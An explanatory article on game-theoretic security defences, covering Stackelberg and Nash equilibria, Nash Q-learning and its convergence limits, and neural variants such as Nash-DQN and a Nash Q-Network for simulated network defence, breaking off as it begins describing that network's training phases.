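# Nash Q-learning and Stackelberg solvers as defences against adversarial agents

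## The game model of attack and defence

Game-theoretic defence treats the attacker as a player who studies the defence and picks the most damaging reply to it. The defender chooses the defence that performs best against that reply. Researchers have applied this approach to airport patrols, computer networks and, more recently, systems of interacting AI agents. Two families of methods compute such defences. Nash Q-learning uses repeated play to learn how both sides should act in a game of many steps, and newer versions use neural networks. Stackelberg solvers calculate the best strategy for a defender who moves first and whose strategy the attacker can observe.

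The usual alternative is to tune a defence to past attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) contrasts anticipating attacks with reactive patching, which deals with security failures only after they happen. Patching remains weak even with more data, because changing the defence also changes which attack is worth making. If every recorded theft hit one server and the security team moves all its guards there, the next thief has good reason to try another. Testing a defence against a fixed set of opponents can mislead in the same way. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents, which exploit the quirks of those opponents and remain vulnerable to anyone who plays differently.

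### Players, payoffs and strategies

A game describes a situation in which each side's result depends on what the other does. Rasmusen (2009) gives its essential elements as players, actions, payoffs and information. The players here are a defender and an attacker. An action is one thing a player can do, such as inspecting a server or breaking into it. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

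In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but most real security problems are general-sum games, in which the payoffs need not cancel. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that an attacker cares about the cost of mounting the attack and its propaganda value, neither of which may matter much to the defender.

A player using a mixed strategy chooses its actions at random with fixed probabilities, as when a guard rolls a die to pick a patrol route. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits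 to a strategy first, and the other observes it and plays a best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the first player commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given that response.

### An audit of two resources

Suppose a defender can audit one of two resources. Resource A is worth 4 to an attacker and resource B is worth 1. The attacker attacks one of them and gains its value only if the defender is auditing the other. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

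Let *p* be the probability that the defender audits A. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and yields 4(1 − *p*) on average. An attack on B succeeds with probability *p* and yields *p* on average. The attacker chooses the target with the larger expected payoff, so the defender chooses *p* to make that payoff as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the payoff from A and raises the payoff from B, so the larger payoff is smallest when the two are equal. Solving 4(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 0.8, and the defender's expected loss is then 0.8 whichever target is attacked.

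| Defence | Loss if A is the target | Loss if B is the target | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Audit A with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Audit each half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Always audit B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

A defender with a log full of attacks on A would always audit A. This defence loses nothing against the attackers in the log, but it loses 1 against an attacker who best-responds. Splitting audits evenly loses 2 against the same attacker, because it leaves A, the more valuable resource, open half the time.

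The last column of the table gives exploitability, the measure used in much of the later evidence. It is how much more a defence loses to its worst-case attacker than the best possible defence would lose to its own. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) defines it for a single strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. For the defender, the value of the game is −0.8 and the worst-case payoff of always auditing A is −1, so that strategy's exploitability is 0.2. Many papers instead report the sum or average for a pair of strategies, one for each side, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

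Results against particular opponents can understate how exploitable an agent is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for 100,000 episodes of Leduc poker, a miniature poker game common in research. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a strong opponent produced by an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Against exact best responses, it lost 4.78, summed over the two seats, slightly more than the 4.74 lost by an agent that picks its moves at random.

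Exploitability has two practical limits as a measure. First, computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for a game such as no-limit Texas hold'em, with around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an attacker against the frozen defence and measure its winnings. These tend to understate the true figure because a trained attacker can miss the best reply. Against random play in Leduc poker, their neural-network version found 86 per cent of the exact total. Second, in games that end only in a win or a loss, a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, even though an attacker may need a great deal of training to find that line.

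### When commitment changes the result

In the audit game, the defender's expected loss is the same whether or not the attacker observes the audit probabilities. If the defender commits to a strategy, the attacker's best reply is the one that hurts the defender most, because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The best commitment is therefore the strategy with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is *p* = 0.8.

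If both sides choose at once, the attacker can guarantee an average gain of 0.8, whatever the defender audits, by targeting A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The defender can guarantee an average loss of no more than 0.8, so the Nash equilibrium value is also 0.8. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and game theorists call this shared amount the value of the game. Conitzer (2016) concludes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that Nash and Stackelberg strategies therefore coincide in such games. In his example, rock-paper-scissors, openly committing to rock is foolish, but openly committing to play each move with probability one third does no harm.

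Only the draw needs to be secret. If the attacker could see which resource the defender is auditing today, a defender who audits A with probability 0.8 would lose 1 on four days in five and 4 on the fifth, an average of 1.6. Randomising only increases the loss against such an attacker, so the defender should always audit A and accept a loss of 1.

In general-sum games, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria can differ. In one example, the attacker still values A at 4 and B at 1, but the defender loses only 1 if the attacker takes A, which is easy to replace, and 4 if the attacker takes B. When both sides choose at once, the defender audits A with probability 0.8 in equilibrium, the attacker goes for A with probability 0.8, and the defender loses 0.8 on average. A defender who can commit to a slightly lower audit probability, *p* = 0.79, loses only 0.21 on average, because the attacker then expects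 0.84 from A and 0.79 from B and so goes for A. Without commitment, this outcome is not stable. If the attacker were sure to go for A, the defender would want to audit A every time, and an attacker who foresaw that would switch to B.

The strategies can also differ. Conitzer uses the following game, as do Korzhyk and colleagues. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
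|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down whatever the column player does, so if both players move simultaneously, they choose Up and Left and get 1 each. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player answers with Right and the row player gets 2. Committing to play Down with a probability just over one half still makes Right the column player's better answer, and raises the row player's expected payoff to nearly 2.5. As Conitzer points out, announcing a strategy without a binding commitment would not work, because the row player would always want to switch to Up and gain an extra point.

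At exactly one half, the column player is indifferent. The standard definition, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that ties go in the leader's favour. This assumption mostly serves to make the optimum well defined, since the leader can usually turn the tie into a strict preference by shifting its probabilities slightly.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, under that assumption, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash payoffs, so the power to commit never hurts the leader. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower then picks a best response that is at least as good for the leader as the follower's own Nash strategy.

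The Stackelberg and Nash equilibria also require different knowledge. To compute a Stackelberg commitment, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only has to observe the defender's strategy. In simultaneous play, the attacker can't observe that strategy and needs the defender's payoffs to work it out. Korzhyk and colleagues find this requirement much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that it may be why deployed systems use the Stackelberg model. They add that simultaneous play can be the better model where surveillance is difficult, such as when officers work undercover and no insider exposes them.

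### Games that unfold over time

An intrusion usually takes more than one move, so it can be modelled as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step, the players' joint action determines their payoffs and the next state. The state might record which machines in a network the attacker controls. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes games in which the next state may depend partly on chance and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later payoffs count for less. With finitely many players, states and actions, such a game always has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

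The way to analyse a Markov game is to cut it into one-step games. The stage game is the game at a single state, with future value counted in its payoffs. The Q-function supplies those payoffs. It gives the estimated long-run payoff of a joint action *a* in a state *s*:

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the immediate payoff, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state is *s*′, and *v*(*s*′) is the payoff the player can expect from *s*′ onwards. The sum runs over all possible next states.

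The best strategy for a single round may no longer be best once future rewards are counted. Suppose that resource B in the earlier zero-sum audit contains a password whose theft is worth a further 3 to the attacker in later rounds, after discounting. Both resources are then worth 4 in the stage game. The defender should split its audits evenly and expect to lose 2. If it still audited A with probability 0.8, it would expect to lose 3.2 to an attacker who targets B.

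Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to find the values *v* in the two-player zero-sum case. His method starts from any guess, solves the stage game at every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. The guesses converge to the correct values. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that general-sum games have no counterpart to this procedure, because a general-sum stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs and so has no single value to use in the next guess. Nash Q-learning has the same problem when it updates its Q-functions from experience.

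A network defender observes the game only partially, seeing alerts and log entries but not the attacker's foothold. Game theorists model this with information states. An information state groups all the histories of play that a player cannot tell apart, so a strategy assigns probabilities to actions for each group. In poker, one information state covers every hand that the opponent might hold.

### What a model has to specify

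Anyone who computes a defence in this way has first to write the game down, and the guarantee covers only that game. Rasmusen's four elements serve as a checklist:

- Players: how many there are, and whether several attackers count as one. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, notes that the guarantees of a Nash equilibrium mean less outside two-player zero-sum games.
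- Actions: everything each side can do. A best response is only the best of the listed actions, so an attack that nobody listed lies outside the guarantee.
- Payoffs: what each outcome is worth to each side. If resource B is really worth 3 to the attacker and the defender believes 1, auditing A with probability 0.8 loses 2.4, where a correct calculation would have held the loss to about 1.7.
- Information: what each side sees before it acts. In the audit, an attacker who sees the draw doubles the loss.

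Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that classical security games assume all players, including the attacker, are perfectly rational, while real players have limited computation. People often don't play the equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a classroom game in which each student names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, but in experiments the average is around 30, so anyone who names 0 loses.

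In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes cannot hurt a defender who plays the equilibrium, because that strategy already accounts for the worst case, though the defender gives up the chance to exploit those mistakes. General-sum commitments lack this protection. In the version of the audit where B matters most to the defender, committing to *p* = 0.79 loses the defender 0.21 if the attacker correctly chooses A. But the attacker prefers A by a margin of only 0.05, and if it misjudges this and attacks B, the defender loses 3.16.

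## How Nash Q-learning works and when it converges

Shapley's method for solving a Markov game requires the payoffs and transition probabilities in advance. A defender who doesn't know them can estimate the Q-function from experience instead, and the standard way to do so is Q-learning. In its original form, Q-learning serves one learner in an environment that nobody else is changing. The learner keeps a table with an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every state *s*. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′, it updates one entry:

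Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) · Q(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

The maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in the new state, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks slowly enough to correct early errors but fast enough for random noise to die away.

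### Why a second learner breaks it

The simplest way to extend Q-learning to a game is to let each player run its own copy and treat the other players as part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find two faults in this approach. The Q-table distinguishes only the learner's own actions, although the payoff also depends on what the other players do. The maximum over the learner's own actions is also no longer a sensible estimate of the next state's value.

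Both faults appear in the zero-sum audit. When the defender audits A, it loses nothing if the attacker targets A and 1 if the attacker targets B. A single entry for "audit A" averages the two results, and the average shifts whenever the attacker changes how often it targets each one. If the defender learns to audit A, a learning attacker moves towards B. The defender then switches to auditing B, and the attacker returns to A, where a success is worth 4.

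Taking the maximum also selects a single action, while the best defence is to audit A with probability 0.8. If the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy, the defender loses 0.8 on average with either audit, so its two table entries are equal. The defender then cannot work out from those entries how often to audit A.

Independent learners sometimes succeed. *Multiagent Learning II*, a set of lecture slides, counts the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo among the successes of this approach. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics* studies two-player, two-action games in which both players usually take the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally pick at random. In many of these games, the learners reach a Nash equilibrium. In others they never settle, and some of the resulting chaotic play earns more on average than any Nash equilibrium of the game. However,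 those averages are earned against another learner, and a defender facing an attacker who best-responds needs a worst-case guarantee, which independent Q-learning doesn't provide.

### Minimax-Q for zero-sum games

Michael Littman published a repair for two-player zero-sum games in 1994, under the name minimax-Q. It changes the table and the estimate of the next state. The table now holds an entry Q(*s*, *a*, *b*) for every pair of actions, *a* for the defender and *b* for the attacker. In place of the maximum, the update uses the value of the stage game at *s*′:

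V(*s*′) = max over the defender's mixed strategies of [min over *b* of the expected Q(*s*′, *a*, *b*)]

In the audit, the defender's payoffs are 0 and −1 when it audits A, and −4 and 0 when it audits B. Its best mixed strategy against the worst reply is to audit A with probability 0.8, as before, which gives V = −0.8. A linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation, finds both numbers.

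*An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) describes minimax-Q as essentially the learning counterpart of Shapley's method. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that minimax-Q converges to the correct values in any zero-sum game, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. The attacker has to keep trying all of its actions, but it doesn't have to play well or settle on a strategy. Real attackers have no reason to keep trying every action, but a designer who trains a defence in a simulator can program the simulated attacker to do so.

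The defender must also see the attacker's action to know which entry to update. It does not need to see the attacker's payoff, because that is the negative of its own.

### The Nash Q-learning update

In a general-sum game, the defender can no longer find the attacker's payoff by reversing the sign of its own. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed an extension to these games in 1998 and published the full account as Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Each learner keeps one table for every player, itself included, and each table has an entry for every joint action. One round of learning goes as follows:

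1. In state *s*, the learner chooses an action, usually by playing its part of an equilibrium of the current stage game and sometimes by exploring at random.
2. It observes the joint action *a*, the reward *r_i* of every player *i*, and the next state *s*′.
3. It treats the current estimates at *s*′ as the payoff tables of a one-step game and computes a Nash equilibrium of that game. NashQ_i(*s*′) is player *i*'s expected payoff in that equilibrium.
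4. It updates every player's table:

Q_i(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) · Q_i(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r_i* + γ · NashQ_i(*s*′)]

For example, suppose the defender's current estimate for some joint action is −2. The players take that action, the defender receives a reward of −1, and the game moves to a state where the stage game is the zero-sum audit, worth −0.8 to the defender. With γ = 0.9, the joint action's value based on this step is −1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −1.72. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway from −2 to −1.72, which gives −1.86. The learner makes the same calculation for the attacker, using the attacker's reward and equilibrium payoff.

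With one player, Nash Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is minimax-Q, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum stage game gives the same value.

### What the convergence proof requires

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the theorem in its present form. With infinite exploration and suitably shrinking learning rates, the tables converge to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium if one of two conditions holds throughout learning:

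- Every stage game that the learner meets has a global optimum, which is a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff in that game.
- Every stage game that the learner meets has a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium where no player would lose if another player deviated.

The players must also use that global optimum or saddle point in every update. The stage games include all those built from intermediate estimates during learning, so checking the true payoffs is not enough.

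The global-optimum condition covers games in which all players share one payoff, and the saddle-point condition covers two-player zero-sum games. Shoham and colleagues point out that both conditions are formally broader than these cases, but that natural examples outside the two cases are hard to find. They think a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy either condition at every step, and that it is hard to check beforehand whether it does.

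The general-sum audit, where the attacker most wants A but the defender loses 4 if an attack on B succeeds, meets neither of the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even this game with two resources. No joint action is best for both sides, because the attacker does best by attacking an unguarded A and the defender does best when the attack fails. In the only equilibrium, the defender audits A with probability 0.8 and loses 0.8 on average. This equilibrium is not a saddle point, because the defender's average loss would rise to 3.2 if the attacker deviated by always attacking B.

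The algorithm also needs a lot of information about the other players. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, state the assumption for their own variant that every player can observe every other player's reward at each step. All players then compute the same tables from the same observations. In a real intrusion, a defender has no full record of the attacker's actions and cannot see what each one was worth to the attacker. Simulators can supply both, which is one reason most work on these methods uses them.

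### Bowling's counterexample

The first proof, from 1998, allowed the learner to meet a mixture of the two kinds of stage game. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the proof does not hold for such a mixture. It relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the largest error in the tables by at least the factor γ, but Bowling gave a counterexample game in which the largest error grows.

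The game starts in a state where nothing happens except a move to a second state. There the players play a two-by-two game once, and then everything ends. Bowling uses a small quantity ε for the differences between payoffs. With ε = 0.1, the payoffs in the second state are these:

| Joint action | Correct payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Up, Right | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
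| Down, Left | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Down, Right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every estimated payoff is within 0.1 of the correct one. With the correct payoffs, the only equilibrium is Down and Right, which is a saddle point worth 0.9 to each player. With the estimated payoffs, the only equilibrium is Up and Left, which is a global optimum worth 1.1 to each. Each table satisfies one of the conditions, but errors of at most 0.1 in the entries produce an error of 0.2 in the value of the state.

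That error then passes back to the starting state. With γ = 0.9, the correct value there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose the current estimate is 0.9. The update replaces it with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the largest error in the tables rises from 0.1 to 0.18, although under the lemma it should be at most 0.09.

The counterexample refutes the lemma but does not show that learning fails in this game. The same round of updates corrects the payoffs in the second state, since the game ends there, and the next round would then correct the starting state. A game with loops has no such last state from which to correct the earlier ones.

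Bowling traces the flaw to a missing case. The proof covers a correct stage game with a global optimum, and an estimated stage game with a saddle point, but not a correct saddle point paired with an estimated global optimum. He excludes that mixture by requiring that all the stage games, including the correct ones, have global optima, or that all of them have saddle points. Hu and Wellman's 2003 version has the strengthened condition. Bowling thought the result still fell short of a guarantee. A table that satisfies the condition now may stop satisfying it after the next update, and the kind of equilibrium in the estimates has to match the kind in a solution that is still unknown.

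### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two games where the convergence conditions do not hold. In both, two players start in the lower corners of a three-by-three grid and try to reach a goal in the top row in as few steps as possible. If they try to enter the same non-goal square, both stay where they are. In one game each player has its own goal, and in the other they share a goal in the middle of the top row. The shared-goal game also has a barrier above each starting square that blocks an upward move half the time. The sure route to the shared goal is through the middle of the bottom row, which only one player can enter at a time.

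Learning converged consistently in the game with separate goals, which has several equilibrium paths but a single equilibrium Q-function. It sometimes failed to converge in the game with the shared goal, which has three equilibrium Q-functions. The stage games in both violated the theorem's conditions, so those conditions are sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

Hu and Wellman also compared Nash Q-learning with independent Q-learning. Pairs of Nash Q-learners were more likely to find a path optimal for both, and both players did better if at least one of them used Nash Q-learning. These results come from a game in which both players can win, so they are weak evidence of how Nash Q-learning would perform against an attacker who gains from the defender's failure.

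Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) ran a harder test in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*. They used a single-state game with two equilibria, one where each player always takes the same action and one where each mixes evenly between its two other actions. The players repeat the game with a discount factor of 0.8. Nash Q-learning oscillated in most runs and did not reach an equilibrium. Because the game has only one state, a large state space or unexplored rare states cannot explain the failure.

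### Choosing among equilibria

The shared-goal game and the one-state game both have more than one equilibrium, and step 3 of the algorithm does not specify which one to compute. Bowling illustrates the problem with a coordination game in which two players each choose action 1 or action 2, and receive 2 each if they match and nothing if they don't. Always matching on action 1 is an equilibrium, and so is always matching on action 2. If one player computes the first equilibrium and the other computes the second, both expect 2 but get 0.

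In a Markov game, this mistake also affects the values stored in the Q-tables. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that players who update from different equilibria may diverge. Bowling and Veloso explain that the players cannot wait until learning is over to agree on an equilibrium, because the choice at one state changes that state's value, which changes the stage games at all the states leading to it. The number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, twenty states that each contain a coordination game with two matching equilibria allow 2^20 combinations, or over a million.

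A designer can impose a rule for choosing an equilibrium, such as always taking the first one the solver finds, but every player must follow it. Correlated Q-learning, which Amy Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 2002, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action through a shared signal and no player gains by deviating from it. This makes the stage games easier to solve, but the players still have to select the same equilibrium. A defender and an attacker have no way to agree on a rule and no shared signal that both would trust. In a zero-sum game they need neither, because all equilibria have the same value and any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker.

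### The cost of each update

Nash Q-learning has to solve a stage game every time it updates an entry. If the game is two-player and zero-sum, this means solving a linear program. In general-sum games, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as Zehfroosh and Tanner note. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest of them, which are called complete. In practice, solvers handle small payoff tables well, and the worst cases become a concern as the number of actions grows. With three players, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in zero-sum games.

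The joint-action table grows faster still. With *n* players and *m* actions each, one player's table has *m*^*n* entries per state. If each player has ten actions, a two-player game needs 100 entries and a ten-player game needs 10^10, which take up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. The learner needs ten such tables, one for each player. It must also visit each entry many times, so even unlimited memory would not help much. Treating nine attackers as a single coalition reduces the number of players to two but leaves each table as large as before, because the coalition has 10^9 joint actions.

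The number of states grows in the same way. If each of 20 machines in a network is either compromised or clean, the network has about a million states. Neural-network versions of the algorithm estimate the entries instead of storing them, but the convergence theorem does not apply to these versions.

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues found a more basic limit in 2006. According to Prasad and colleagues, the result shows that traditional methods based on Q-values are not enough to compute Nash equilibria in general-sum games. More memory or faster solvers would not remove this limit, but an algorithm can get around it by searching over strategies as well as values.

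### Whether equilibrium is the right target

Shoham and colleagues argue that these difficulties all arise because researchers adopted the Nash equilibrium without first stating what problem it was supposed to solve. Their main complaint is that a player can't decide what to do from an equilibrium alone. A minimax strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, but a Nash strategy is a best response only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium, and nothing in the definition gives them a reason to. They also ask why an equilibrium of each stage game should matter to players who are playing one long game.

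In the general-sum audit, for example, the Nash defender expects to lose 0.8 but loses 3.2 if the attacker chooses B. A defender who ignores the attacker's payoffs and guards against the worst case audits A with probability 0.2, and loses 0.8 whichever resource the attacker chooses. The Nash strategy therefore has the same expected loss as the cautious one, but does not guarantee that the defender will lose no more than that.

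The paper separates four questions that research on learning in games might answer:

- How do people actually learn when others are learning too?
- How can a designer who controls all the agents get them to a good joint result?
- Which learning methods are in equilibrium with one another, in the sense that no player would gain by switching to a different method?
- What is the best learning method for one agent against a given class of opponents?

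Shoham and colleagues prefer the last question and think Nash Q-learning fits none of the four. Their example is the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams entered programs that traded in several markets at once. The teams thought about how rival programs might behave, but their own programs computed no Nash equilibria and focused mostly on predicting prices.

Ozdaglar and colleagues accept part of the criticism and narrow the claim. They regard most of these algorithms as ways to compute an equilibrium, not as accounts of how self-interested players would learn. Under that reading, the need for shared information and coordination is harmless, because a designer who runs both sides in a simulator can observe all the rewards and choose the equilibrium. It remains open whether the real attacker resembles the simulated one. Prasad and colleagues reply more briefly that their work matters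 if one accepts that equilibrium is a useful goal, a premise they do not defend.

For security, the objection is strongest in general-sum games. It does not apply to minimax-Q, whose guarantee holds against every attacker in a zero-sum model. The alternative that Shoham and colleagues prefer has the same weakness as any defence tuned to known opponents, which is that an attacker can behave unlike any opponent in the given class.

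### Later algorithms with stronger guarantees

Later work has mostly added guarantees by restricting the class of games or by changing what the learner computes. Some of it keeps the Nash Q-learning update and analyses how fast it learns. Zehfroosh and Tanner's Delayed Nash Q-learning starts every estimate at the highest possible value, which encourages exploration, and changes an estimate only after the players have tried the corresponding joint action a fixed number of times. The paper gives a bound, which holds with high probability, on the number of steps where the players do noticeably worse than the Nash equilibrium. The method still requires a global optimum or a saddle point in every stage game.

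*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) bounds each player's regret in two-player zero-sum games of *H* steps, for a version where the learner knows the game and updates every entry each round. Regret here is the average amount, weighted towards recent rounds, by which a player falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. After *t* rounds, it is at most (*H* + 1)²/(*H* + *t*) at each state. In a ten-step game that pays at most 10 in total, the bound is about 0.12 after 1,000 rounds.

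Prasad and colleagues drop the stage-game conditions. One part of their algorithm, ON-SGSP, estimates the value of the current strategies and another adjusts the strategies in small steps, so it never solves a stage game. They claim that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in any finite discounted general-sum game, provided that all the players use it and that play can always get from any state to any other. A game that ends when an intruder steals something doesn't meet the second condition, and for such games they suggest restarting from a random state at intervals. The claim is consistent with the hardness results because it puts no bound on how long convergence takes. In their experiments, ON-SGSP always reached an equilibrium in the one-state game. It also outperformed Nash Q-learning in a two-player game with 810,000 states, where it needed about 21 iterations per state. Each player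 must still observe the other players' actions and rewards.

Other methods remove that requirement. *Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015) lets each player learn from its own rewards and converges in weakly acyclic games, where, from any starting strategies, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium in which no player randomises. The audit is not such a game, because its best responses cycle between A and B. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich cover zero-sum games in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and adjusts its strategy in the direction that seems to improve its payoff. If both learn at the same speed, they can circle the equilibrium forever. If one learns much more slowly, its strategies come close to the equilibrium on average, after a number of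 episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required.

The players must learn at very different speeds. For an error of ε, the theorem sets one learning rate in proportion to ε^10.5 and the other in proportion to ε^6, though Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these figures. The players must also agree beforehand which of them will learn slowly. A designer training a defence in a simulator can make the defender the slow learner, but cannot arrange this with a live attacker.

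*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) proves that a single method converges under similarly limited information in both two-player zero-sum games and games where any number of players share the same payoff. Each player keeps a quickly changing estimate of the payoffs of its own actions, a strategy that moves gradually towards the best response to that estimate, and a slowly changing estimate of the value of each state. The slow estimate keeps the long-run values steady while the opponent's behaviour changes. The players approach a Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to how often they explore at random. The conditions for Nash Q-learning were built around the same two classes of game.

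Donmez and colleagues report that most recent work on general-sum games aims for coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends a joint action, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations. Efficient algorithms can learn such equilibria from experience, but the defender's half of the joint play guarantees nothing if the attacker departs from it.

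## Nash Q-networks in a simulated computer network

A neural network computes the estimates from a description of the state, using one set of adjustable numbers, or weights, for all states instead of storing a separate estimate for each in a table. Learning from an intrusion on one machine therefore also changes the estimates for similar states, including some that never came up in training. But correcting one estimate can make others worse, and the convergence proof for the table does not allow for this.

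*Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) gives a guarantee for a simpler kind of approximation, in which Q-functions are weighted sums of *d* given features of the state and joint action. Its bound on total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. The bound is polynomial in *d* and in the length of an episode, although *d* may grow with the number of players. The result does not extend to neural networks, because they learn their own features.

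### Nash-DQN

The earlier neural version of Nash Q-learning takes its name from the deep Q-network, or DQN, which is Q-learning for a single learner with a neural network in place of the table. Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal (2019), in *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria*, wanted to remove two costs of the tabular algorithm: the size of the table and the need to solve a stage game at every update. They split each player's Q-function into two parts:

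Q_i(*s*, *a*) = V_i(*s*) + A_i(*s*, *a*)

V_i is the value of the state to player *i* in equilibrium, and A_i, the advantage, is what a particular joint action adds to or subtracts from it. The advantage always has the same quadratic shape. If two players each choose one number, player 1's advantage is:

A_1 = −*c*_1(*a*_1 − μ_1)² − 2*c*_2(*a*_1 − μ_1)(*a*_2 − μ_2) − *c*_3(*a*_2 − μ_2)² + *c*_4(*a*_2 − μ_2)

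Neural networks output V, μ and the coefficients for each state, with *c*_1 always positive. If player 2 plays μ_2, every term containing *a*_2 − μ_2 is zero. This leaves −*c*_1(*a*_1 − μ_1)², so player 1 does best by playing μ_1. The same argument applies to player 2, so μ_1 and μ_2 form a Nash equilibrium and V is its value. The networks therefore output the equilibrium directly, and the algorithm needs no solver. Training reduces the squared difference between Q_i(*s*, *a*) and *r_i* + γ · V_i(*s*′), so the target contains the equilibrium value of the next state, as in the tabular algorithm.

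This shortcut suits markets better than computer networks. Casgrain and colleagues assume that actions are quantities on a continuous scale, that each player's payoff is concave in its own action, and that every player sees the full state. They test the method on traders whose buying and selling moves an asset's price, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) applies it to carbon-offset credits. A defender deciding which machine to restore chooses from a list of separate options, not a continuous scale. Players in the Nash-DQN equilibrium also never randomise, although the best defence in the audit game requires randomising.

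A different algorithm with the same name works when each player chooses from a list of actions. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) uses it for two-player zero-sum Atari video games. For any state, the network outputs one Q-value for each pair of actions, and a standard solver finds the equilibrium of the resulting payoff matrix. The target for each update uses the equilibrium at the next state, computed from an older copy of the network so that the target doesn't shift every time. The method is essentially minimax-Q with a network instead of a table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it in the same form.

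### The Nash Q-Network

Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, apply Nash Q-learning to network defence. They model the conflict between defender and attacker as a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which each side has its own observations. Their system has three neural networks. Each side has a policy network that turns its observations into action probabilities. The third, the critic, takes both sides' observations and outputs a payoff matrix with an entry for every pair of defender and attacker actions.

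Training repeats three phases:

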